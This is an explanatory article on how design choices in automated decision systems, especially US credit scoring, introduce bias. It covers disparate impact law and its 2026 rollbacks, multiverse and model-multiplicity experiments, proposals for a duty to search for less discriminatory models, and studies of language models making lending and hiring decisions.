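# Rules, guidance and developer choice in automated decision systems, from credit scoring to domains without rules

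## How an automated decision is built and what rules can reach

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to make one. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The organisation that builds a system is its developer and the one that uses it on people is its deployer, though a large bank may be both.

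An automated decision system is usually built around a statistical model, a formula that turns information about a person into a prediction. The developer estimates the formula's weights from records of past cases. Building a model involves many design choices, decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. Any of them can introduce bias, a systematic disadvantage to some group in the system's errors or outcomes. American lenders have worked since the 1970s under explicit rules about some of these choices. Developers in many other fields had few such rules or none, and made these choices themselves.

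### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a $10,000 loan and the lender rejects her within seconds. People made most of the choices that led to that rejection long before she applied.

A developer first has to decide what the system will predict. A lender wants creditworthy customers, but databases don't record creditworthiness directly, so the developer picks a target variable, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The usual target is default, but a creditor has to choose how many months of missed payments count as default, as Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. In the model that *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes, a bad borrower is anyone who fell at least 60 days behind within 18 months of taking the loan. A scorecard in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*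 (2026) sets the limit at more than 90 days. Someone who fell 70 days behind and then caught up could be a bad borrower in the first model and a good one in the second. If such delays are more common in one group, such as people with irregular pay, the 60-day limit counts against that group even when its members eventually repay. A target can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) calls this particularly pernicious, because developers treat the recorded outcomes as the truth and test everything else against them.

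The developer then needs records of how past borrowers repaid, which exist only for people who received a loan. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which contain 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications with no repayment outcome. About 46% of all the applications came with a credit score below 660. LendingClub approved none of these, so the records don't show how any such applicant would have repaid. Where lenders refused a group heavily in the past, predictions for its members rest on little evidence. This need not always disadvantage the group, however. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites work by Rambachan and Roth suggesting that, under certain conditions, a model may favour people whom earlier loan officers treated unfairly. This is probably because the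 few applicants a biased officer approved were unusually safe borrowers.

Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the data. It is hard to know whether this works. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and saw 169 default. The paper, whose author co-wrote an earlier analysis of the same records, concludes that they do not identify the bias that reject inference is supposed to correct. The bank's data could not show which of two different assumptions about the refused applicants was correct.

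The law restricts discrimination by characteristics such as race, sex and age, which define protected classes. A developer can easily leave these facts about an applicant out of a model, but proxies for them are harder to deal with. A proxy is a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. In a study of credit scores, the Federal Reserve proposed testing for proxies by re-estimating the model within a single demographic group. If a variable stops predicting the outcome, it was a proxy. Kumar and colleagues object that this test examines variables one at a time. They cite legal scholar Talia Gillis's finding that the variables in US mortgage data, taken together, predict race better than a postal code does. A developer can therefore remove every suspicious variable and still leave most of the information about race in the data.

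Our applicant also left the box for income blank. The developer may have dropped incomplete records from the training data, filled the gaps with estimates, or, as in the 90-day scorecard, given missing income its own category. Bias can enter because people tend to leave out an answer they expect to hurt them, and such people may be concentrated in disadvantaged groups. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, removed values from three standard datasets, one of them on credit risk, and measured the gaps between groups in favourable predictions and in error rates. Deletion gave the smallest gaps on average, even though it can discard more records from disadvantaged groups. But its effect often depended on the algorithm used with it, and three datasets with artificially removed values are weak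 support for a general rule. A developer would have to test the particular combination of method and algorithm.

Whether a simple or a flexible model is safer depends on the data. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from car insurance in which risky drivers tend to buy red cars, but Asian drivers buy them because red is a lucky colour. A simple model penalises careful Asian drivers, while a more flexible one could separate the two cases. When the records are biased, the simple model is safer, because a flexible one can reconstruct race or sex from combinations of seemingly harmless items. Several models may also be about equally accurate but disagree about the same applicant, which researchers call model multiplicity.

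The model produces a probability, perhaps an 8% chance of default, and someone at the lender has chosen to refuse every applicant above 7%. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) observes that this cut-off may reflect the institution's appetite for risk, the design of the product or the state of the market. A fairness test on approvals therefore measures the model and the cut-off together. A small change in the cut-off can mean refusing a large part of a group whose scores cluster near it.

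After launch, the lender should check how the loans turn out and who is applying. A recession can change the mix of applicants, and a model that treated groups alike in testing may stop doing so. Retraining makes the earlier problem worse, because the new records contain only people the old model approved.

Tracing a disparity to the choice that caused it takes some skill. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students with training in machine learning a lecture on these stages, then asked them to explain a harm in a field of their choosing. The group working on finance blamed "biases of developers". Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. Answers this general don't show developers what to change, though one class with half an hour for discussion is weak evidence about professionals. The researchers want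 developers to find and revise the choice that caused the harm, instead of adjusting the finished model until some fairness measure looks acceptable.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic or a close proxy for it, as a lender would by taking points off women's scores. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected class without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court first set out the disparate impact theory in 1971, in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

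A disparate impact claim has three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular practice produces a disparity. The defendant can then offer a business justification, which in employment law means showing that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, such as another practice or model, would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. In the loan case, the applicant's lawyers would show that the lender approves women less often, and the lender would show that its score predicts default. The applicant's lawyers would then have to offer a model that predicts default about as well and refuses fewer women.

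Much of the argument is about that last step. Courts and agencies have disagreed about whether the alternative must be "equally effective" or only "comparably effective", how much extra cost a defendant must bear, and who should do the searching. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the company should have a duty of reasonable search. The company holds the data and already compares candidate models for accuracy, so comparing them for disparity adds little work. In 2013 the federal housing department left the burden with the claimant, reasoning that a defendant would otherwise have to prove a negative. That concern applies less to a duty of reasonable search, which a company can meet by showing what it tried.

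Lawyers and auditors often measure the size of a disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable outcomes in the protected class divided by the rate in the comparison group. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a lender approves 42% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. If the lender then relaxes its cut-off so that 80% of women and 90% of men pass, the ratio rises to 0.89, although no applicant's score has changed. The ratio is only a screen. Kumar and colleagues note that courts in credit disputes generally expect a comparison among qualified applicants, which raises the question of who counts as qualified.

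The rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. In October 2026 the EEOC was close to withdrawing the guidelines and had sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's summary, which the National Law Review quotes, says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply them.

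The two theories can conflict. Reducing a disparity requires looking at race or sex, which opponents regard as a step towards disparate treatment. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The legal risk depends largely on how the developer uses the information. Setting a separate cut-off for each race is plainly risky. Building several models without any racial data, and using such data only to compare the results, is much easier to defend.

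### What can constrain a choice

How easily a rule can be changed depends on who made it. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies cannot repeal them. Agencies write regulations under powers granted by statute. Regulations are also binding, but the agency can later rewrite them. Guidance is an authority's published statement of what it expects or how it reads the law. It does not bind in the same way, although a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance takes a risk. A court ruling on the meaning of a statute stands until a higher court or the legislature changes it.

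These differences had practical consequences in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. The Act itself did not change, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate impact claims are more secure under housing law. HUD (2026), the housing department, proposed in January to delete its own disparate impact regulation, and in August it still described the deletion as a proposal. Whether or not HUD deletes it, the Supreme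 Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims remains controlling law, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) stresses. An agency can also leave the law unchanged and stop enforcing it, as the Federal Trade Commission did with disparate impact in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

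Private instruments also matter. A technical standard sets out an agreed method for tasks such as testing or documenting a system, and it is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. A contract binds whoever signs it. In 2020, for example, the lending company Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm examine its model for racial disparities. An internal policy binds an organisation only as long as the organisation keeps to it. The builders of the 90-day scorecard left out age and number of dependents "for ethical reasons", but they were free to add them back at any time.

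Rules also apply at different points in the system. An input rule, such as a ban on using race, restricts the variables but not the target or the cut-off. It can even hinder testing. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgages, so regulators have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses. A process rule requires steps such as validation, documentation or monitoring, as in US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk management. A developer can complete every step and still produce a large disparity. An outcome rule, of which disparate impact is the main example, covers the combined effect of all the choices but leaves the developer to work out which one to change. An explanation rule requires the lender to give a refused applicant reasons. These may help her spot an error in her file, but they will not show whether the lender refuses women more often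 than men.

A field with no rules of its own may still come under general law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including most American hospitals. Its reach narrowed on July 24, 2026, when the health department removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The ban on intentional discrimination stayed in place. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data in nearly every sector and restricts significant decisions that are based solely on automated processing. These laws rarely specify a target variable or a cut-off, so for any particular system one has to ask which choices a rule settled, who made the rest, and what happened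 to the people it scored.

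## Experiments on how much design choices change outcomes

Rules leave developers many choices. To test whether competent developers would still arrive at roughly the same model, researchers have built the same system many times, making different choices each time. The resulting models often match in overall accuracy but refuse different people.

### Equal accuracy, unequal approvals

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would default. A perfect model would approve 60 in each group. Two imperfect models each make 20 mistakes per group but distribute them differently.

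| Model | Group | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | Total approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 5 | 70 | 80% |
| 1 | B | 5 | 15 | 50 | 80% |
| 2 | A | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80% |
| 2 | B | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80% |

Model 1 approves 60 − 5 + 15 = 70 people in group A and 60 − 15 + 5 = 50 in group B. Its adverse impact ratio is 50/70 = 0.71, which fails the four-fifths test. Model 2 has a ratio of 1.00. The lender has no obvious commercial reason to prefer either model, because both produce 120 loans, of which 20 go bad. The choice makes a large difference to group B, because Model 1 refuses 15 of its 60 reliable borrowers, compared with 5 of the 60 in group A.

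This is the simplest form of model multiplicity. Two models can each get 20% of cases wrong but fail different people, because accuracy measures only how many cases a model gets wrong. The statistician Leo Breiman described this in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect". Black and colleagues explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can, in practice, treat two models as equal if their performance differs by less than some margin that suits the application. Developers produce such models in ordinary work whenever they try another set of variables or another way of filling gaps in the data. Changing what the model predicts can also produce them. In models of US tax audits, researchers reduced disparities without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

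Similarly good models can disagree about a large share of people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier estimates for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. The choice among similarly good linear models could change the prediction for 44% of defendants, and the choice among similarly good decision trees could change it for 69%.

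A developer, however, can't place errors by hand as the table does. The developer has to build models from the available data to find out whether any of them is like Model 2.

### One system built 61,440 times

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, did this on a large scale. They borrowed multiverse analysis from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding holds under other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. The analyst lists the choices, builds a model for every combination and compares the results. Their models used census survey records to predict which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They note that developers of such a system, unlike developers of credit scores, have no clear guidelines to follow.

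The experiment varied nine choices. Developers usually think about some of these, such as the type of model, the cut-off and whether to leave out race and sex. They rarely think much about others, such as whether to group ages into bands or how to divide the records between training and testing. Combining the options produced 61,440 models.

The researchers scored each model on its equalized odds difference, which compares error rates between racial groups and ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the loan example, Model 1 approves 55 of the 60 reliable borrowers in group A and 45 of the 60 in group B, a gap of 17 percentage points. It also approves 15 of the 40 bad borrowers in group A and 5 of the 40 in group B, a gap of 25 points. Model 1's score is the larger gap, 0.25, and Model 2's score is 0.

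Across the 61,440 models, the score ranged from 0 to 1 and was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). The most influential choice was how to divide the records between training and testing, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the score. A developer can divide them at random or balance the two parts by insurance status, race, or both. The cut-off accounted for 8% of the variation, and its interaction with the division of the records for another 31%. Marking only the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when the developer had balanced the two parts by insurance status, but the fairest ones on average with any other division. The choice of whether to use race and sex, which an input rule would settle, explained at most about half a percent of the variation by itself.

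These numbers probably overstate the variation a sensible developer would face. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, so many of the models were not serious options, though most performed similarly on a second measure. A useless model that gives everyone the same answer also gets a perfect fairness score. And the score is based on the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the records. In a group of a few people, one or two mistakes can push the error rate to 100%. This may partly explain both the spread and the surprising influence of how the records were divided. Because they studied a single task, Simson and colleagues say only that such choices can matter.

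In a further experiment, Simson and colleagues kept the models the same and changed only the fairness test. They built 28 tests by combining options such as comparing every racial group separately or grouping all minorities together, dropping the smallest groups, and testing only on US citizens or on residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom to choose tests "fairness hacking". For instance, grouping all minorities together lets a low error rate in one group offset a high one in another.

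This is a problem for outcome rules, because a rule that limits disparity without specifying which groups to compare, or on which population, leaves a company free to pick a test that it passes. The researchers recommend publishing the results of every plausible test, which takes little computing because nobody has to retrain the model. Finding the most influential design choices can also take little computing, since a random 1% of the 61,440 models gave almost the same ranking of the important ones.

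Later studies suggest that the ranking differs from one system to another. For *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) built 900 models that predict which jobseekers in Germany will stay unemployed for more than a year. Each model could answer "yes", "no" or, when the prediction was uncertain, "either", and the researchers calibrated it so that its answer should include the true outcome 90% of the time. The type of model explained 31% of the variation in how often the models answered "either". The amount of training data also had an effect, as did rescaling the variables, which had hardly mattered in the insurance study. Leaving out personal characteristics again made almost no difference.

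The German models also show how the choice of groups can hide a problem. The typical model's answer included the truth 91.1% of the time for non-Germans as a whole, slightly above the target. The figure was 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women. An auditor who checked only nationality would have missed these gaps, though they are much smaller than those in the insurance study.

Just as no single design choice reliably matters most, no established bias-reduction method is consistently the best. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods and an ordinary model on FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets assembled because most fairness research had relied on a few flawed ones. The tests covered 136 combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, with five random divisions of the data each, for 5,440 models in all. In many cases the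 methods changed the fairness and accuracy scores by 0.01 or less. Where a method reduced the gap between groups, accuracy often fell. The ranking of the methods changed from dataset to dataset, so a regulator who required one method would get good results in some cases and none in others. Almost 60% of the datasets come from the United States, so the corpus provides weaker evidence about other countries.

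### The case for a duty to search

If better models often exist and nobody can say in advance which choices lead to them, someone has to search for them. Black and colleagues would give this duty to the company, as part of the business justification that a defendant already has to offer. They reason that a model is hardly necessary if another one predicts equally well and refuses fewer people from the protected class. The company should therefore have to show that it searched reasonably for alternatives before using the model. A claimant could still win by finding an alternative that the company had missed.

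The proposal would partly revive older law. In the early 1970s several federal appeals courts required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect. In 1975 the Supreme Court described proving an alternative as the claimant's task, and Congress adopted that framework in 1991. Black and colleagues respond that the 1975 ruling did not expressly reject the earlier approach, and that some courts kept asking employers about alternatives even after 1991.

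They list four things a company would need:

- a way to collect or estimate applicants' demographic data, with safeguards for it
- a test for disparities before launch and at intervals afterwards
- a search procedure, with a record of why the company stopped searching when it did
- a procedure for deciding when to adopt an alternative

How much a company must spend would depend on the size of the disparity. The company should at least make any change that pays for itself, such as buying extra data that improves accuracy enough to cover the cost. It could not refuse on the grounds that it had already invested in the old model.

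Black and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court did not rule out such a search when it struck down race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The court objected to using race in decisions about individuals, they say, and a developer who compares two models makes no such decision. They concede that some technical methods, such as training a model to equalise approval rates, may raise legal problems.

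An independent monitor found less discriminatory versions of Upstart's lending model, which gives the argument some practical support, although Upstart disputed that they were accurate enough. The argument's political prospects have worsened, however. Black and colleagues expected the EEOC, the consumer bureau and the housing department to introduce the duty through guidance and regulations, but in 2026 all three had withdrawn from disparate impact or were doing so. Courts could still adopt the duty where statutes allow disparate impact claims, and states could write it into their own law.

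### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines whether such a search is feasible. Solon Barocas also co-wrote the proposal for the duty, and the paper supports much of that proposal but complicates it.

It is also hard to define what counts as an alternative model. Suppose a claimant proposes a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records, and also approves every person who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is worthless because it only repeats the old answers and can't predict whether future borrowers will repay. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measured results alone can never establish that one model is a valid alternative to another, so a court also has to consider how the model is likely to perform on new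 people. Comparing two models of the same type is fairly safe. If the lender used a simple formula and the claimant offers a huge neural network, the court needs to judge whether the network's better results would hold for new applicants.

A lender may choose at random between two models that looked identical during development. A year of applications might then show that the other model would have had a smaller disparity. The new data can help the lender decide what to do from now on, but it is a poor basis for blaming the lender for a difference it could not have seen.

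A lender might also argue that accuracy makes some disparity unavoidable, which can be true when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in group A would repay, but only 40 of 100 in group B. A perfect model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. To approve 50 in each group, it would have to refuse 10 people in group A who would repay and accept 10 in group B who would not, which would reduce its accuracy to 90%. So a lender whose model is 95% accurate could not remove the disparity without losing accuracy, but one whose model is 80% accurate has plenty of room to do so.

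Laufer and colleagues prove the general version. They define a model's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how costly a bad loan is. An equally useful model with no disparity exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers overall, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of good borrowers in each group, with group 1 having the higher share. In the example, λ is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to the 90% accuracy above. Few real models come close to such a limit, but the theorem covers every possible way of sorting these people, including ways that no model could learn from the information on an application form. It can therefore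 show that an alternative is mathematically possible, but not whether anyone can build one.

The computing problem is similar. Deciding whether a fairer model exists at a given level of utility is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A lender could cite this as an excuse, but Laufer and colleagues show that, with full information about the population, a fast method can get as close to the best answer as desired. If the law required an alternative to be noticeably better, not just slightly, a company that had searched well would face little legal risk.

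They then tried a deliberately simple search. They trained many versions of a model on random resamples of the same data, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on people who were not in that data. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, picking the best of 100 decision trees cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points with no significant loss of utility. With random forests, which combine many trees, the gap fell by about 1 point and utility rose slightly. With logistic regression, a simple formula, the gap fell by 1.7 points but utility also fell. On the German Credit dataset, which is small and had little disparity to begin with, the search had no measurable effect.

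Even when the search worked, it often missed the best candidate. With random forests on Adult, it picked the version that later proved to have the smallest gap only 37% of the time. An honest company will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose. Black and colleagues suggest that, under the proposed duty, a rejected alternative could count as evidence against the company. If courts judged rejected models with hindsight, a company would be safer not searching at all. It would be fairer to judge the company by what its tests showed when it made the choice.

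Searching through hundreds of models also carries a statistical risk, because one will look fair on the test data by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this discrimination hacking, or "d-hacking", by analogy with researchers who rerun an analysis until they get a significant result. Such a model may be no fairer than the others when it is used on real applicants.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, give reason to take luck seriously. They kept every design choice fixed and changed only which records the model happened to learn from. For each dataset they drew 101 random resamples of the training data, trained a model on each and counted how often the models agreed about the same person. Their measure is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, give the same answer:

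agreement = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict no and yes. If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If they split 50 to 51, it is about 0.5, and the decision is effectively as arbitrary as a coin toss. With random forests on the COMPAS data, nearly a quarter of defendants scored about 0.5, and about half scored below 0.7. But the models had fairly similar average error rates for the two racial groups, so a group fairness test would not have revealed this disagreement.

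Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote, and withheld any prediction on which agreement was below 0.75. On almost every dataset, the gaps in error rates between groups became small or disappeared, even though they used no method designed to improve fairness. They conclude that much of the unfairness in earlier research came from measuring only one model, or a few, that happened to come out badly. On Adult, one of two exceptions, the gap between men and women in wrongly negative predictions fell only from 6.3 to 4.1 points. On 244,107 mortgage applications from New York, voting cut errors sharply for both Hispanic and other applicants, but the already tiny gap between them rose from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

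The study by Cooper and colleagues undermines searches that compare single models. The results of Laufer and colleagues fit this fairly well, since their search helped on Adult, where Cooper and colleagues found a stable gap, and failed on German Credit, where Cooper and colleagues found none. A company should therefore retrain each candidate design many times and compare the averages. If one set of variables gives a smaller disparity across 100 resamples, the improvement is probably real. The study doesn't show that disparate impact is mostly an illusion, because it measured error rates, while disparate impact law concerns approval rates. Two groups can have equal error rates and very different approval rates if their recorded outcomes differ. Both measures also depend on records that may be biased.

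Someone must still decide the cases on which the models disagree. Meyer and colleagues surveyed members of the public, who most favoured letting a human expert decide. Respondents strongly opposed the usual practice of picking one good model and ignoring the rest, and they liked a random draw least of all, although some philosophers recommend it. But the voting method on Adult withheld more predictions for men than for women, so sending those cases to human review would mean more delay and more human judgment for men. If a lender instead takes no action on an uncertain application, it has in effect refused the applicant.

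### Language models as decision-makers

All of these experiments used models trained on tables of past cases. A lender or employer can now give an application to a general-purpose language model, with written instructions (a prompt) to make a decision. The developer might not choose a target or any training data. The main choices left are which model to use, what information about the applicant to include and how to word the prompt.

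Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested these choices on mortgage applications that real lenders had refused in 2023 in five US states, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made two versions of each application. One had the original neighbourhood's income level and minority share, and the other had those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. They ran all 8,373 pairs through each of four models with each of four prompts, which produced 267,936 decisions.

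The choice of model made a large difference. Under the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the New York applications when they came from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white ones. A version of Llama tuned for finance still had a gap of 13 points on the same comparison. The largest significant gap for Qwen 2.5 7B was about 6 points, for Black neighbourhoods in New York. The gaps for Mistral 7B were about 2 points at most.

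The researchers also tried three prompts meant to make the models fairer. One asked for unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and the third cast it as a fair lending examiner. None of the prompts consistently reduced the disparities, which grew in some conditions. A developer could more directly remove the most obvious signal by leaving the minority share out of the application, though a model might still respond to other details that correlate with race.

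Mistral's decisions were even-handed, so an audit of approval rates alone would have passed it. But when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues point out that refused applicants rely on these reasons to decide what to fix before they reapply. Across the models, the fairness prompts also widened the gap in how often the reason was just "Other", which is hard to contest.

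All four models in the experiment are small and far behind the best systems of late 2026. The experiment used only applications that a real lender had refused, so its refusal rates don't describe ordinary applicants. It does show that two models of similar size can treat the same file very differently.

In hiring, even the direction of the bias depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance a candidate to a phone interview, using real job advertisements and 24,024 matched pairs per model in which the name suggested either a white or a Black applicant. The one model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, much as human employers have done in field experiments. The bias reversed in later generations. The results for gender followed the same pattern, and models that favoured white-sounding names also tended to favour male ones.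 Only the name changes within a pair, so these gaps measure the model's response to the name alone, while a real employer's adverse impact ratio would also reflect differences between the applicants' résumés.

Prompts have been no more dependable in hiring than in lending. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Other experiments it cites found bias against women or minorities, and one found that fairness instructions hid the bias without removing it. Some of this conflict probably comes from differences in the models, tasks and wordings that researchers used, and employers have to make the same choices.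 An employer could find and correct a 2023 model's bias against Black applicants, then end up with a gap in the other direction when its supplier switched to a newer model.

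## Credit scoring rules in the United States

Developers of credit scores in the United States have less freedom than the researchers in these experiments. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the files that credit bureaus keep on borrowers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Federal agencies have added regulations and guidance on how to build, test and explain a score. Most of the specific rules concern variables, data and explanations, so lenders still choose the target and the cut-off. Until July 2026, a broader rule, the effects test (credit law's name for disparate impact), also covered the combined result of all these choices.

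### Which variables a lender may use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act at first banned credit discrimination based only on sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights, such as objecting to improper debt collection. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to implement the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. Under the official commentary, which the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) restates, age is the only one of these characteristics that a scoring system may use as a variable.

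Regulation B also addresses a few proxies by name. A lender may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether the directory lists it under her name, because directories in the 1970s usually listed a married couple under the husband's. A lender also may not discount income because it comes from part-time work or a pension, though it may consider how long the income is likely to last. These rules are easy to follow and check, but they cover only proxies someone had already noticed. Regulation B does not mention the default rate at an applicant's college, a variable whose use later got a lender into trouble in Massachusetts.

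The rule on age protects applicants aged 62 or over. A lender may not give them fewer points for age than its experience warrants, or fewer than it gives the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 26, 12 to those aged 26 to 40, and 20 to those aged 41 to 61. It must then give older applicants at least 20 points, and more if its records show that they repay better than the 41-to-61 group. The lender may still give a 22-year-old 15 fewer points than a 50-year-old.

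### The four-part definition of a sound system

To use age this way, a lender needs an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The phrase comes from the Act, and section 1002.2(p) of Regulation B sets four conditions for it. The system must be:

- based on data that compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period
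- developed to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and operating costs
- developed and validated with accepted statistical methods
- revalidated periodically, and adjusted as necessary to keep its predictive power

A lender could meet the first condition by comparing repaid and defaulted loans from the past few years, and the third by testing the score on borrowers left out of the training data. For the fourth, the CFPB sets no timetable but suggests two checks. The lender can compare the default rate in each score band with the rate it expected. If the default rate in one band has risen from 5% to 9%, the score may need adjusting. The lender can also check whether recent applicants resemble the people on whom it validated the system. A lender with few records may use a system built on data pooled from several lenders, but must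 validate it on its own data once it has some.

These conditions leave open most of the choices that the experiments varied. Regulation B doesn't specify how late a payment must be before a borrower counts as uncreditworthy, so a 60-day limit and a 90-day limit could both qualify. It sets no minimum accuracy or cut-off, and it has no rule for choosing among equally accurate models. The first condition refers to applicants, but the regulation prescribes no method for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid.

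According to the CFPB, the definition sets the criteria a system must meet to use age as a predictive factor. Any other system counts as "judgmental". A lender may still use one, but may consider age only to assess some relevant part of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the end of the loan. A lender who leaves age out can therefore ignore all four conditions without breaking Regulation B. Few would want to, because lenders lose money when a score stops predicting default, but this incentive does not protect a small group whose scores are inaccurate.

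### Correcting the file and explaining the refusal

Most scores draw on credit reports, which credit bureaus compile from lenders' records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The Act generally stops them from reporting late payments after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. A borrower can see her file and dispute an entry. The bureau then usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. Lenders that supply the records must also investigate disputes.

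These duties concern the facts in the file, not how a model uses them. If a bureau has confused an applicant with a defaulter of the same name, a dispute should fix the problem, but she has no error to dispute if her file is correct and the score relies on a variable that disadvantages women. The Act's definition of a credit report also generally excludes information from the lender's own dealings with a customer.

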